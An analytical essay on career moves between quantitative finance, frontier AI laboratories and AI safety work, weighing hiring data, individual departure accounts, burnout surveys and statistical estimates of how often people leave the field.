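It is hard to say which industry pays more. Nolan reported that some top OpenAI researchers could earn over $10 million a year, but their pay is not comparable with a new quant's. For students, the cash comparison favours finance. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, quant internships routinely pay more than $30,000 a month, while Herald Business, in *A $1M starting salary?*, reported $18,300 a month for an OpenAI programme. Permanent staff at a laboratory also get shares, which could be worth far more or far less than a trading bonus.

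These comparisons weaken one argument for taking career changers' motives at face value, which is that someone who gives up half their income to work on AI safety presumably has a reason other than money. A quant who joins a laboratory on similar pay, with a stake in a fast-growing company, may have moved for ordinary reasons. The argument is stronger for people who join non-profits, as Holmes did when he took a substantial pay cut to join MATS, but none of the reported figures covers safety jobs at non-profits.

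### Counts in each direction

eFinancialCareers' *Jeff Bezos' secretive new AI lab likes hiring from hedge funds* (2026) gives the only recent count of moves from finance to the laboratories. In one sentence, it cites LinkedIn as suggesting that more than 150 people from hedge funds and trading firms joined Anthropic or OpenAI within a year.

The article doesn't explain the search behind that number or list the jobs that the 150 took. It is also unclear whether all of them came directly from finance. Elsewhere, one of the people it lists as a new laboratory's recruits from finance had spent the previous seven years at a video game company.

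Even if the count is right, finance has lost relatively few people to Anthropic and OpenAI. Jane Street alone had about 3,500 employees and planned to hire more than 500 people in 2026, according to Ekonomim's *Wall Street'in gizemli devi Jane Street yapay zekâ yarışında öne çıktı*. That is more than three times as many people as the two labs hired from the whole industry.

Nobody appears to have published a count of moves from the laboratories to finance. There are only individual cases, and the named ones all involve DeepMind. A director of engineering left in 2025 to become head of research technology at Quadrature, a London trading firm that paid an average of £2.8 million per employee the year before. eFinancialCareers' *AI trading firm paying £2.8m per head hired a Google Deepmind director* (2025) also reports that the hedge fund Balyasny and Jane Street had each hired from DeepMind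 that year. Hedgeweek names one DeepMind researcher who went to Balyasny and another who went to the trading firm Squarepoint.

In October 2026 The Business Times reported that a few DeepMind scientists had joined the trading firms Jump and Citadel Securities. It said such moves happened "more occasionally" than moves to the laboratories. That is a reporter's judgement, but it is consistent with the recruiters' accounts and the trading firms' complaints. More people probably do move from finance to the laboratories than back, but the evidence is too thin to show whether the ratio is three to one or 30 to one.

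Some people also move between AI and trading more than once. Quadrature hired another former DeepMind employee in 2023, and he left after four months to found an AI start-up. A count of moves would include him once in each direction.

### How datasets turn online profiles into job moves

Better counts would have to come from companies that collect online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn. Their software matches each employer on a profile to a company and each job title to a type of work. If someone lists DeepMind until March and Anthropic from April, the dataset records a departure from DeepMind and an arrival at Anthropic. Adding up these records gives the flows into and out of each company.

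The method depends on people keeping their profiles accurate. The investment firm SignalFire (2025), which tracks more than 650 million people, warns that profiles may contain errors or incomplete dates. Some people don't list their employer. Project Prometheus, the laboratory that Jeff Bezos launched, reportedly had hundreds of staff when fewer than 80 people on LinkedIn said they were associated with it.

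Trading firms are also secretive, which could make moves look more one-sided than they are. Suppose 20 people move in each direction between finance and the laboratories. If 90% of those who join a laboratory update their profiles, but only 45% of those who join a trading firm do, the dataset will show 18 moves to the laboratories and nine to finance, a two-to-one preference for AI that doesn't exist.

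Job titles also make staff hard to classify, because the laboratories use the vague "member of technical staff" and Jump now does too. Employer listings still distinguish Jump's researchers from a laboratory's, but they usually don't separate a laboratory's safety staff from its capabilities staff, because a safety team rarely has its own company page. SignalFire similarly left Meta's AI division out of its analysis of the laboratories because LinkedIn does not list the division separately from the rest of Meta.

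### Zeki's arrivals and departures

The most recent figures come from Zeki, a British data company that gave its analysis to Fortune in August 2026. The analysis covers 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, using public information, and excludes managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about two. In 2025, it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

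These ratios partly measure how fast each company is growing. As in the earlier calculation for the whole field, subtracting one from the ratio gives growth divided by the exit rate. DeepMind's growth was 11 times its exit rate in 2023 and equal to it in 2026.

Slower hiring or more departures could each explain the entire fall. The table starts from a hypothetical case in which DeepMind hires 36% of its headcount in a year and loses 3%, a ratio of 12 hires to one departure. Each row shows a different way for that ratio to fall to two.

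| What changes | Hired in a year | Left in a year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 36% | 3% | 33% |
| Only hiring slows | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Only departures rise | 36% | 18% | 18% |
| Both | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The ratio is two in both the second and third rows, even though staff are as likely to leave as before in the second row and six times as likely in the third.

Other evidence suggests that departures did rise. Five current and former employees told Fortune about low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and large offers from competitors. Several of DeepMind's best-known researchers left during the summer. There is less evidence about hiring. Across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and engineering hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. That could have happened without DeepMind hiring fewer people if its competitors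 hired many more. The last ratio is also provisional, because Zeki compiled its data in August, before the third quarter had ended.

The ratios for Anthropic (22) and OpenAI (5.7) are easier to interpret because Zeki also estimated the annual growth of their technical staff, at about 152% and 97%. Dividing each company's growth rate by its ratio minus one gives an annual exit rate of about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. If Anthropic had grown only as fast as OpenAI, with the same exit rate as before, its ratio would still have been about 14. Faster growth therefore seems to explain some of Anthropic's lead but not most of it.

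Those exit rates are rough. The growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. If Anthropic grew at half its average rate in 2025, its exit rate would be half as high. The calculation also divides departures by headcount at the start of the year, which exaggerates the exit rate of a company that more than doubles in size. Dividing by average headcount, which is closer to the rates Rogers preferred, gives about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI.

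Zeki did one simpler calculation that avoids the problem of growth. It found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had since left the company. This is equivalent to losing about 11% of the group each year. Competitors were unusually keen to hire these people, so the rate is a poor guide to DeepMind as a whole. But anyone could do the same count for a well-known safety paper to find out how many of its authors had left and how many had stayed.

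Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. The remaining 40% covers every other destination, including start-ups, universities and trading firms. Fortune's article gives no separate figure for finance.

### SignalFire's figures on moves between laboratories

SignalFire's earlier comparison, published in May 2025, found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says these people joined between 2021 and early 2023. The two-year figures are equivalent to losing about 11% of staff a year at Anthropic and about 18% at OpenAI. Anthropic again kept more of its staff than OpenAI, which gives some support to the exit rates calculated from Zeki's data, although SignalFire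 and Zeki studied different groups of staff in different years.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. Yet DeepMind had kept its recent recruits almost as well as Anthropic had, which is possible because a company can lose few people overall even if most of those who leave go to the same competitor.

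SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted these ratios for company size, though it noted that DeepMind's team was larger. If 11 to one is the unadjusted ratio of people who moved, and DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, then a DeepMind engineer was only about twice as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to DeepMind.

These figures are no longer current. SignalFire (2026), published in June, covers the kinds of staff the laboratories employ but has no newer data on retention or on moves between laboratories.

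Moves between laboratories are also a poor measure of how many people leave AI safety. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He continued to work on safety, but data on moves between laboratories would look the same if he had joined a product team.

### How many of the moves are into safety work

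The people in these reports rarely mention safety. Two traders who left Jane Street for Anthropic told Bloomberg they were excited to be part of the next big thing, and one added that it seemed important to be involved. Johnny Ho, a former quant who co-founded Perplexity, said his company offered quants new and more exciting challenges. Hedgeweek reported that a senior engineer left the hedge fund Citadel for OpenAI to build infrastructure for AI agents. Bloomberg reported that AI developers particularly want quants' skill at making software respond quickly, which is useful mainly for capabilities work.

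Anthropic said that quants' skills overlap with those needed to develop "safer and more capable AI systems", a description that covers both safety and capabilities work. Some of its recruits from finance no doubt join safety teams, but nobody has reported how many.

Glass.ai counted about 3% of staff at four laboratories as working full-time on safety. If the 150 people who left finance for Anthropic and OpenAI were typical of laboratory staff, a rough guess is that about five of them do safety work. The number could easily be 15 or 20, because quants may be more likely than other recruits to go into research, and Anthropic objected that Glass.ai's estimate was too low. It could also be lower than five, because people from hedge funds might suit jobs in finance departments, which SignalFire found employed 5.1% of staff at six laboratories.

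The ratio of arrivals to departures for AI safety could therefore be very different from the ratio for AI companies. Suppose 150 people move from trading firms to laboratories in a year and 15 move the other way, a ratio of ten to one. If six of the 150 go into safety work and three of the 15 come from it, the ratio for safety is two to one. If none of the 15 come from safety work, safety has six arrivals and no departures. It is unclear from the reports of DeepMind staff joining trading firms whether any had worked on safety, so the reports can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth.

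Counts of laboratory staff also miss people who move from finance to organizations in the field outside the laboratories. Holmes's move to MATS is the kind the trader had in mind, but it would not appear in the count of 150 or in the ratios from Zeki and SignalFire.

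## Accounts and surveys of people who leave

Employment records can show that a researcher left Anthropic, but seldom what they worked on or why they left. People who write about their own departures usually explain both. Few such accounts exist, and whether each describes someone leaving AI safety depends on how strictly one defines leaving.

A narrow definition of leaving includes only people who had paid or grant-funded AI safety work and then took up an occupation outside AI development. A broad definition includes anyone who stops doing such work, even if they join a capabilities team or have no new job.

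### Back to a more conventional career

*I'm leaving AI alignment*, by Richard Möhn (rmoehn, 2020), gives the fullest account of a return to an ordinary occupation. Möhn, who lived in Kagoshima, Japan, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. After a year as a research student, he worked part-time to support himself and wrote software that he hoped would persuade safety organisations to hire him, but none did.

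Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, then paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover his own social insurance and savings for periods without income. When the money ended, he applied to two grantmaking funds, and both turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research projects, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while it ran.

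Möhn blamed himself for most of this. His results had not been obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and he had not got to know people who could vouch for him to the funds. He lived far from the cities where alignment researchers work and, for family reasons, did not want to move. His highest degree was a bachelor's, and he was studying the basics of machine learning for the third time. He thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning those basics.

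He could have gone back to part-time work, filled the gaps and tried again, but he didn't feel like it. He had spent four years doing what he thought he should do and now wanted to do something he enjoyed. He could tell whether his software worked, but he always doubted that his research was useful.

Some of these obstacles are common among people who have not left. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk* describes a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or wanted to. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately" limiting, a lack of local, well-paid safety jobs scored 3.11 and a lack of mentorship scored 3.03.

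Möhn left AI safety under the broad definition when he stopped his research. He also left under the narrow definition if he took the software job he planned to look for, though he had been funded for only nine months. He still had some involvement in the field afterward, coordinating applications for a later AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021.

He left mostly because of his own skills, location and funding, and he told readers they should stay, so his departure is little use as a warning to others.

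A case from summer 2026 is less well documented. Someone who was already well connected in AI safety, and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work on it, joined a residency programme in the San Francisco Bay Area. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional path, and cut back on some of the safety work they had been doing before.

The account comes from another resident, who did not think workload alone explained what happened. The person had trouble separating work from the rest of life, in a place where people discussed AI safety over lunch, at home with housemates and at evening events. This looks more like a trial that went badly than a departure, even on the broad definition, because the person gave up only some of their safety work and may never have had a settled job in the field.

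### Into investment and capabilities work

Leopold Aschenbrenner's career move comes closest to the reverse of the trader's. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback. He later founded an investment firm, Situational Awareness, which bets on the consequences of AI progress.

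This counts as leaving on both definitions, because an investment fund's main purpose is to make money for its investors. Aschenbrenner still writes about the dangers of AI and may use his wealth to reduce them, but people don't generally count traders as AI safety workers because they donate to safety research.

His case is weaker evidence about preferences because he did not choose to leave OpenAI. Still, he chose what to do next, and with his record he could probably have found another safety job.

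Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research institute that measures and forecasts AI progress, and founded Mechanize in April 2025. Mechanize builds environments for training AI agents, and its declared aim is to automate all work, which the founders argued would bring enormous economic growth. They now do capabilities work. The critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* feared that young people urged to start something would be drawn to this kind of business.

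The three Epoch staff who founded Mechanize have not left under the narrow definition, because they still develop AI. Under the broad definition, whether they have left depends on whether they were ever in AI safety. People who work on AI risk use Epoch's forecasts, but so do investors and AI companies. For consistency, anyone who counted Epoch's staff as safety workers when measuring the field's growth should count these three as departures.

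### Leaving without a next job

Mrinank Sharma is the best-known recent case of a senior safety researcher giving up the work. After finishing his PhD, he spent two years at Anthropic, where he led the Safeguards Research Team. *Why I Left Anthropic* includes the letter he sent to colleagues before his last day on 9 February 2026. In it, he writes that he studied why AI models flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

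He said he left because he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic and because the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Another reason was that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in a company whose staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He wrote about those pressures in more detail in internal documents, which he cannot share because of confidentiality agreements.

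Sharma wrote that he hoped to "explore" a poetry degree. He also mentioned writing, coaching and community building, and said he did not know what would come next. Newspapers made his plans sound more definite. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the 'world is in peril'* reported that he would work on poetry instead of AI safety, and Eastern Eye ran the headline *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he planned to return to the UK and become "invisible for a period of time".

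Sharma left the field in February 2026 on the broad definition, but his letter doesn't show that he left on the narrow one, because he named no new occupation. He also thought poetry had something essential to contribute to the development of technology, so his later writing could be about AI. Someone who took a year off before joining a safety institute would look the same in the first few months.

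Sharma's departure bears on the trader's claim because he was evidently good at the job. Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, told The Telegraph that Sharma's work had been "critical" to raising the level of safety at Anthropic and other laboratories, as Eastern Eye reported. Colleagues tend to be generous when someone leaves, but Sharma also led a research team at a frontier laboratory within two years of his PhD, which few people do without ability. If "talent-adjusted flow" means that the most able people never stop doing AI safety work, his case alone refutes it. He had come straight from university, so he is not an example of someone returning to trading or software.

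A resignation over AI risk is even harder to classify when the person's job is unclear. Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*. His reason fits a move into AI safety, if he had been doing capabilities work and goes on to campaign for regulation, but it also fits a move out of the field, if he had been doing safety work and stops.

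### Changes of employer that look like exits

Geoffrey Irving has left two prominent AI safety employers while continuing to work in the field. He left Google DeepMind to become a research director, and later chief scientist, at the UK's AI Security Institute. After about two years there, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons, move back to the Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research. He said he would continue to advise the institute, and he encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job.

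When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He later called that view "a bad take", because he found far more scope for independent research outside AI companies than he had expected. Someone who counted only technical researchers would have recorded him leaving in 2023 and returning in 2026, although he worked on AI safety throughout.

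In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) says that he had worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, since the beginning of 2019. He led a team that investigated questions such as how soon very powerful AI might arrive. He was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written principles that guide Claude's behaviour.

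Carlsmith describes himself as one of the safety-focused people working at AI companies. Shaping how a model behaves is a reasonable way to reduce harm from it, though a well-designed character also makes Claude a better product. A critic who thinks all work on commercial models speeds up the race between laboratories would say he has left AI safety. If his account of his purpose is right, he probably still works in AI safety under the main-purpose test.

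| Person | Before | After | Left, narrowly defined? | Left, broadly defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möhn | Grant-funded alignment research | Planned return to software | Yes, if he took such a job | Yes |
| Summer 2026 resident | Residency and other safety work | More conventional path | Unclear | In part |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI safety team | Investment firm | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanize's founders | AI forecasting | Capabilities start-up | No | Yes, if forecasting was safety work |
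| Sharma | Safety research at Anthropic | None named | Not so far as his letter shows | Yes |
| Irving | Government safety institute | Alignment non-profit | No | No |
| Carlsmith | Research for a funder | Designing Claude's character | No | Probably not |

### What a few cases can establish

Aschenbrenner left AI safety for finance, and on the broad definition Möhn and Sharma also left the field. The claims that nobody leaves for finance and that nobody leaves at all are therefore false. The trader wrote only that they knew of nobody who had left. These cases don't contradict that, but they show that the trader's experience is not universal.

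An exit rate cannot be estimated from these cases. On the broad definition, the table contains between three and seven departures in more than six years, depending on whether the resident and the three founders of Mechanize are counted. In a field of 1,100 people, an annual exit rate of 5% would mean about 55 departures a year, and a rate of 10% would mean 110. The few public cases are compatible with both rates, because most people who change jobs are not prominent and do not write about it, so their departures do not become public.

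The reasons leavers give are also a selected sample. Möhn ran out of funding, Sharma wanted a different life, and OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. None of the three said the danger from AI had turned out to be small. People may rarely leave because they have changed their minds about the risk, but it is equally possible that those who get bored with AI safety or decide it is useless don't publish their reasons.

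### The 2026 survey of people in high-impact work

A survey can reach people who would never write a public account. In 2026 Clearer Thinking, which makes psychological tools and runs studies, surveyed people about the mental strain of working on problems such as AI risk, animal welfare and global health. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, presented the results in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026).

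About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Fifty-nine per cent reported some experience of burnout, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges. The most common problem was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough (60%). Few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said the challenges at least moderately reduced their effectiveness.

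Julian Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) brought these figures into the discussion about AI safety. It reports 80 respondents. Hazell assumed that the AI safety workers among them resembled the rest or were worse off, but said he hadn't checked.

With 80 respondents, chance alone gives the 45% a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either side. The way Clearer Thinking recruited them is a more serious problem. It used an open invitation to a survey about psychological challenges, and people who had experienced such challenges had more reason to take part. The invitation also welcomed people who had stopped doing high-impact work, so some of those who said they had considered leaving may have already left.

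The burnout figure is less alarming when compared with a survey of other workers. Consulting Magazine (2025) reported that 55% of the US workforce was experiencing burnout, citing Eagle Hill Consulting's *Workforce Burnout Survey 2025* (2025), an Ipsos poll of more than 1,400 employees. Eagle Hill's figure counts people who were burned out at the time, while Greenberg's counts any experience of burnout, which is likely to be more common. The two surveys give no reason to think that people in high-impact work burn out more than other employees.

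### Whether the strain comes from the subject or the job market

Readers of Hazell's post disagreed about what caused the strain. One compared the results with surveys of academics, found with GPT's help. Among about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The reader suspected that the strain in AI safety came from the familiar conditions of long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and that people found it more flattering to blame worry about the fate of humanity.

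Another reader objected that academia has poor pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. The reader argued that if people in AI safety are just as strained without those pressures, the subject itself probably causes some of the harm. A reply said that many people in AI safety do lack job security, because they move between fellowships, extensions and short grants and have to apply again every few months. It added that postdocs are insecure too, but their contracts usually last for years.

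The reply is right about people near the start of their careers and describes Möhn's experience well. It explains much less about Sharma, who led a team at one of the field's richest employers.

A larger survey could fairly easily test whether job insecurity or the subject itself is the main cause of strain. If insecurity is the main cause, people with permanent jobs should report much less strain than people on short grants. If the subject is the main cause, that difference should be small, and safety researchers should report more strain than capabilities researchers at the same laboratory with similar contracts and hours. The answer matters for retention because funders can offer longer grants but can't make the subject less frightening.

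### Why considering leaving is not leaving

Hazell's post and Greenberg's interview have made the 45% figure the nearest thing to a statistic about departures, but it measures thoughts of leaving, which are common among employees. SurveyMonkey found that 60% of workers who were struggling or burned out had seriously considered quitting in the previous three months, as had 22% of those who were thriving or coasting. If 22% of the remaining workers in the second group quit each quarter, 63% of the group would be gone within a year, and few employers lose staff that fast.

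The question in the 2026 survey is also broader than quitting, because it includes people who thought only about working less. Someone who cuts back from 60 hours a week to 40 may stay in the field longer as a result.

Estimating an exit rate from the survey would require knowing how many of the people who consider leaving go on to leave. Suppose 100 people enter AI safety together and 45 of them consider cutting back or leaving in the next five years. The field would lose less than 1% of the group a year if one in ten of those 45 left during that time, and about 5% a year if half of them did.

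There are reasons to expect a low share. One reader of Hazell's post argued that stress and motivation both come from believing that the stakes are very high and too few people are working on the problem. The people under most strain may then find it hardest to justify stopping. A programme manager in the field gave the same explanation for burnout among people who don't work especially long hours, saying there is always another reason to carry on. If they are right, many people could burn out while few leave, at least until they become too exhausted to continue.

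The 45% figure covers only leaving because of psychological challenges, so it would miss departures for other reasons. Möhn stopped mainly because he had no money, and Irving left the AI Security Institute for his family.

Clearer Thinking promised respondents complete anonymity, which probably made them more honest but makes it hard to find out what the same people did next. A follow-up study could let each respondent create a private code and use it again a year later. Asking even 200 AI safety workers whether they were considering leaving, and a year later whether they had left, would show how often people who consider leaving do leave. The researchers would have to follow up with people who didn't answer the second time, since those who had left would have the least interest in replying.

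## Why departures are hard to count and why they might be rare

No complete list exists of the people who have worked in AI safety, so it is hard to count those who have left. Doctors and solicitors have to renew a registration, which lets their regulators know when they stop practising, but a safety researcher can stop without telling anyone. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* puts the number of people working on existential risks from AI at "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand". That range is so wide that the number could fall from 3,000 to 1,500 and still be within it.

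Even hiring needs, a better-studied part of the job market, are poorly documented. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) aimed to collect everything published about them in the field, and found that the only sources were often outdated or unreliable. Employers have much less reason to publicise departures than vacancies.

### People whom the counts leave out

Many people who give up on AI safety never had a job in it. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a software developer in Canada who was burned out from coding by early 2023 and decided to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. The developer took a master's degree in policy, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, and emailed a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks. After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology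 policy and to every hiring organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report. They got no interviews, and a year after the end of a government internship, the developer stopped trying.

The developer was never an AI safety worker in the sense used here, so they don't count as a departure. But a person deciding whether to attempt the switch should care as much about failing to find a job as about finding one and then leaving. Suppose 100 people attempt the switch, 40 find a job, and 36 of those are still in the field a year later. One-year retention among those hired is 90%, but only 36% of the people who tried are working in AI safety.

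Kidd has written that producing a researcher takes a long time, "with a high drop-out rate". He gave this as a reason for MATS to focus on speeding up people already heading into the field rather than converting people from outside it. If he is right, many of those who drop out do so before they reach a fellowship, so they are missing from alumni records.

Other people have no employer to leave. One long-standing participant in online discussions of alignment took up trading in 2020 with no experience, did it almost full-time for a couple of years, and then cut back. They traded their own money, so no staff page would show a move into or out of finance. Their alignment work may never have been a job either, in which case this was not a departure by the definitions here, even though a skilled person spent a couple of years on trading instead of AI safety.

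Grant-funded researchers are only slightly easier to follow. A funder knows when a grant ends but may not know whether the researcher then found a job, is living on savings while applying for another grant, or left the field. Even when someone knows where a researcher went, people disagree about whether moving to capabilities work counts as leaving.

### How leavers drop out of sight

People moving into AI safety have good reasons to be visible. They ask for advice, take courses with other newcomers, and publish work to show employers. Someone who goes back to a law firm has no similar reason to tell the people they met in AI safety, and may find telling them embarrassing.

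Former colleagues also lose touch, which can make departures look rarer than they are. Suppose someone met 40 career changers, ten of whom have since left the field. If that person has lost touch with seven of the ten, they now know 33 career changers, of whom three have left. The share who left looks like 9% when it is really 25%. Working from an old list, such as everyone who took a particular course in 2023, would avoid this error because the list would still include people who had lost touch.

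Even if many readers of the trader's post, *Bottlenecks in AI safety*, also know of nobody who left, that would add little evidence that departures are rare. People who read long posts about AI safety are mostly still interested in it, and many of them know each other. If 50 readers have the same 30 acquaintances, they have observed 30 careers between them, not 1,500.

### What knowing of no departures can establish

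Suppose someone has followed 30 career changers for a year each and would hear about any departure. If each person has a 5% chance of leaving in a year, the chance that all 30 stay is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%, so it would not be surprising if none had left.

Hearing about no departures would be even less remarkable if the observer didn't learn of every departure. If the observer hears about only half of them, the chance that a given person leaves and the observer finds out is 2.5%. The chance of hearing about no departures is then 0.975<sup>30</sup>, or about 47%.

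The same calculation gives an upper limit on the exit rate. The usual statistical convention is to rule out any rate that would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no departures. For 30 people followed for a year, that rules out annual exit rates above about 10%. If half of departures stay hidden, the limit rises to about 19%.

Many observers have also known their acquaintances for less than a year. If the 30 people arrived at a steady pace over the past 12 months, the observer has known them for six months on average. The table shows the chance that an observer knows of no departures under each set of assumptions.

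| True yearly exit rate | Followed for a year, all departures known | Followed for a year, half known | Followed for six months, half known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| 5% | 21% | 47% | 68% |
| 10% | 4% | 21% | 46% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 4% | 21% |

In the second column, an observer is about 13 times as likely to know of no departures if the exit rate is 2% as if it is 10%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. In the last column, the same observation is less than twice as likely at the lower rate, so it is much weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how long the observer has known people and how reliably the observer hears about departures.

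These figures assume that people leave independently, but a closure or a failed funding round can push several people out together. That makes years with no departures more common for the same average exit rate, so observing no departures is weaker evidence of a low exit rate than the table suggests.

The trader's claim was also narrower than the one tested here, because it concerned moves from AI safety to the alternatives open to able people in competitive industries. If 10% of safety workers left each year and one in ten of those went into finance, only 1% a year would make the reverse of the trader's move. Someone who followed 30 safety workers for a year and heard about every departure would still have a 74% chance of seeing none of them leave for finance.

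### Too little time to leave

If a field doubles every year and few people leave, about half its members arrived within the past year, and only one in eight was there three years ago. AI safety as a whole has probably grown more slowly. With few exits, 29% of members would be in their first year if the field grew 40% a year, and 17% if it grew 21%.

This matters because people may be less likely to leave soon after they join. A newcomer has just worked hard to get in, often has a grant or contract that lasts some months, and has not had time to find out whether the work is making progress. If nobody leaves in their first two years and 20% of the remaining members leave each year after that, a field that doubles every year loses about 4% of its members a year. If growth slows to 20%, the losses rise to about 11%, because more members have passed the two-year mark.

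Nobody in that example has become less satisfied. When a field's growth slows, its exit rate will rise anyway, and critics could mistake the rise for disillusionment, just as people could mistake today's low rate for contentment. Reporting exits by length of service would prevent both mistakes.

### Belief, selection and pay

Departures may still be rare, but that should influence an outsider only if people stay because experience keeps convincing them that the danger is real and the work helps.

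Lasting belief in the danger is the explanation most favourable to the trader. It predicts that departures become rarer after alarming incidents and more common after long quiet periods. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a longtime LessWrong reader who became involved in AI safety describes remaining sceptical, deep down, that AI could cause extinction or escape human control within a few years, until the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that people can enter the field half-convinced and that events can strengthen their belief. The attack was in July 2026, which is too recent to show whether the belief lasts.

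The best-documented leavers, including Möhn and Sharma, gave reasons other than no longer believing that AI is dangerous. If that belief were what kept people in the field, most leavers should be people who had lost it. People who still hold it may leave because they cannot get funding or no longer want the job.

Selection alone could produce a low exit rate, even if people's experience in the field did nothing to keep them there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* compares MATS's admission rate to Harvard's. People who get in have usually shown commitment for months or years, and they probably would have stayed in most jobs they had wanted that badly. If selection is the explanation, few people should leave after getting in and many should drop out before that, which is what Kidd described.

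MATS has become much harder to get into, so it could compare its own cohorts to test whether selection explains the low exit rate. If selection is important, the 2026 fellows should be less likely than the 2022 fellows to have left after the same amount of time. But the later group also enters a field with more money and jobs, so a lower exit rate could have another cause. If selection does explain most of the low exit rate, the trader's readers could learn little from it, because they have passed tests of ability but not tests of whether they want to work on AI safety.

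Pay can explain low departure rates only at the frontier laboratories. In *Joining Jane Street*, an engineer who left the technology industry for a trading firm writes that finance has always been willing to compete for talent, but only a few fast-growing technology companies are (Databricks, Anthropic and OpenAI are named). The engineer had also come to see finance as less unethical than before, and technology as much more unethical. A safety worker at Anthropic therefore has less to gain from moving to finance than someone at an ordinary software company.

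But laboratory salaries cannot keep people at non-profits, where the LinkedIn analysis found most fellowship alumni working. If pay mattered most, non-profits should lose many more people than laboratories do, both to finance and to the laboratories. Pay does not fully explain retention at the laboratories either, since the rough exit rates derived from Zeki's data were about three times as high at OpenAI as at Anthropic, and both pay extremely well. High pay could eventually increase departures, because staff whose shares become valuable when a laboratory lists on the stock market may be able to afford to stop working.

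### What happened when FTX's money disappeared

When money is plentiful, researchers whose projects end can stay in the field by getting another grant or a job at an expanding organisation. According to the trader, METR, which tests frontier models, had raised around $71 million in commitments in recent months, and Geoffrey Irving's new non-profit had a grant of $160 million. The trader also expected over $10 billion more from laboratory employees once their companies went public. If money is the main reason few people leave, many should leave when it runs out.

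In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with its grantmaking body, the FTX Future Fund. Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the fund had launched only that February and aimed to spend up to $1 billion in 2022. Some researchers at leading universities never received the money it had promised them. Others were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to.

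The loss to AI safety was smaller than the headline figures. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, citing The New York Times, says that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of that. The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, still a lot at the time. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* calculates that AI safety donations from the main funders linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources) had been growing by an average of about $13 million a year. It warns that its figure for FTX may be too high, since the fund may not have paid all the grants it announced.

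Some people's careers did change. Korbinian Kettnaker had to drop out of a PhD at Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. But the Future Fund supported work on several kinds of risk, so a PhD student who lost a grant was not necessarily an AI safety researcher.

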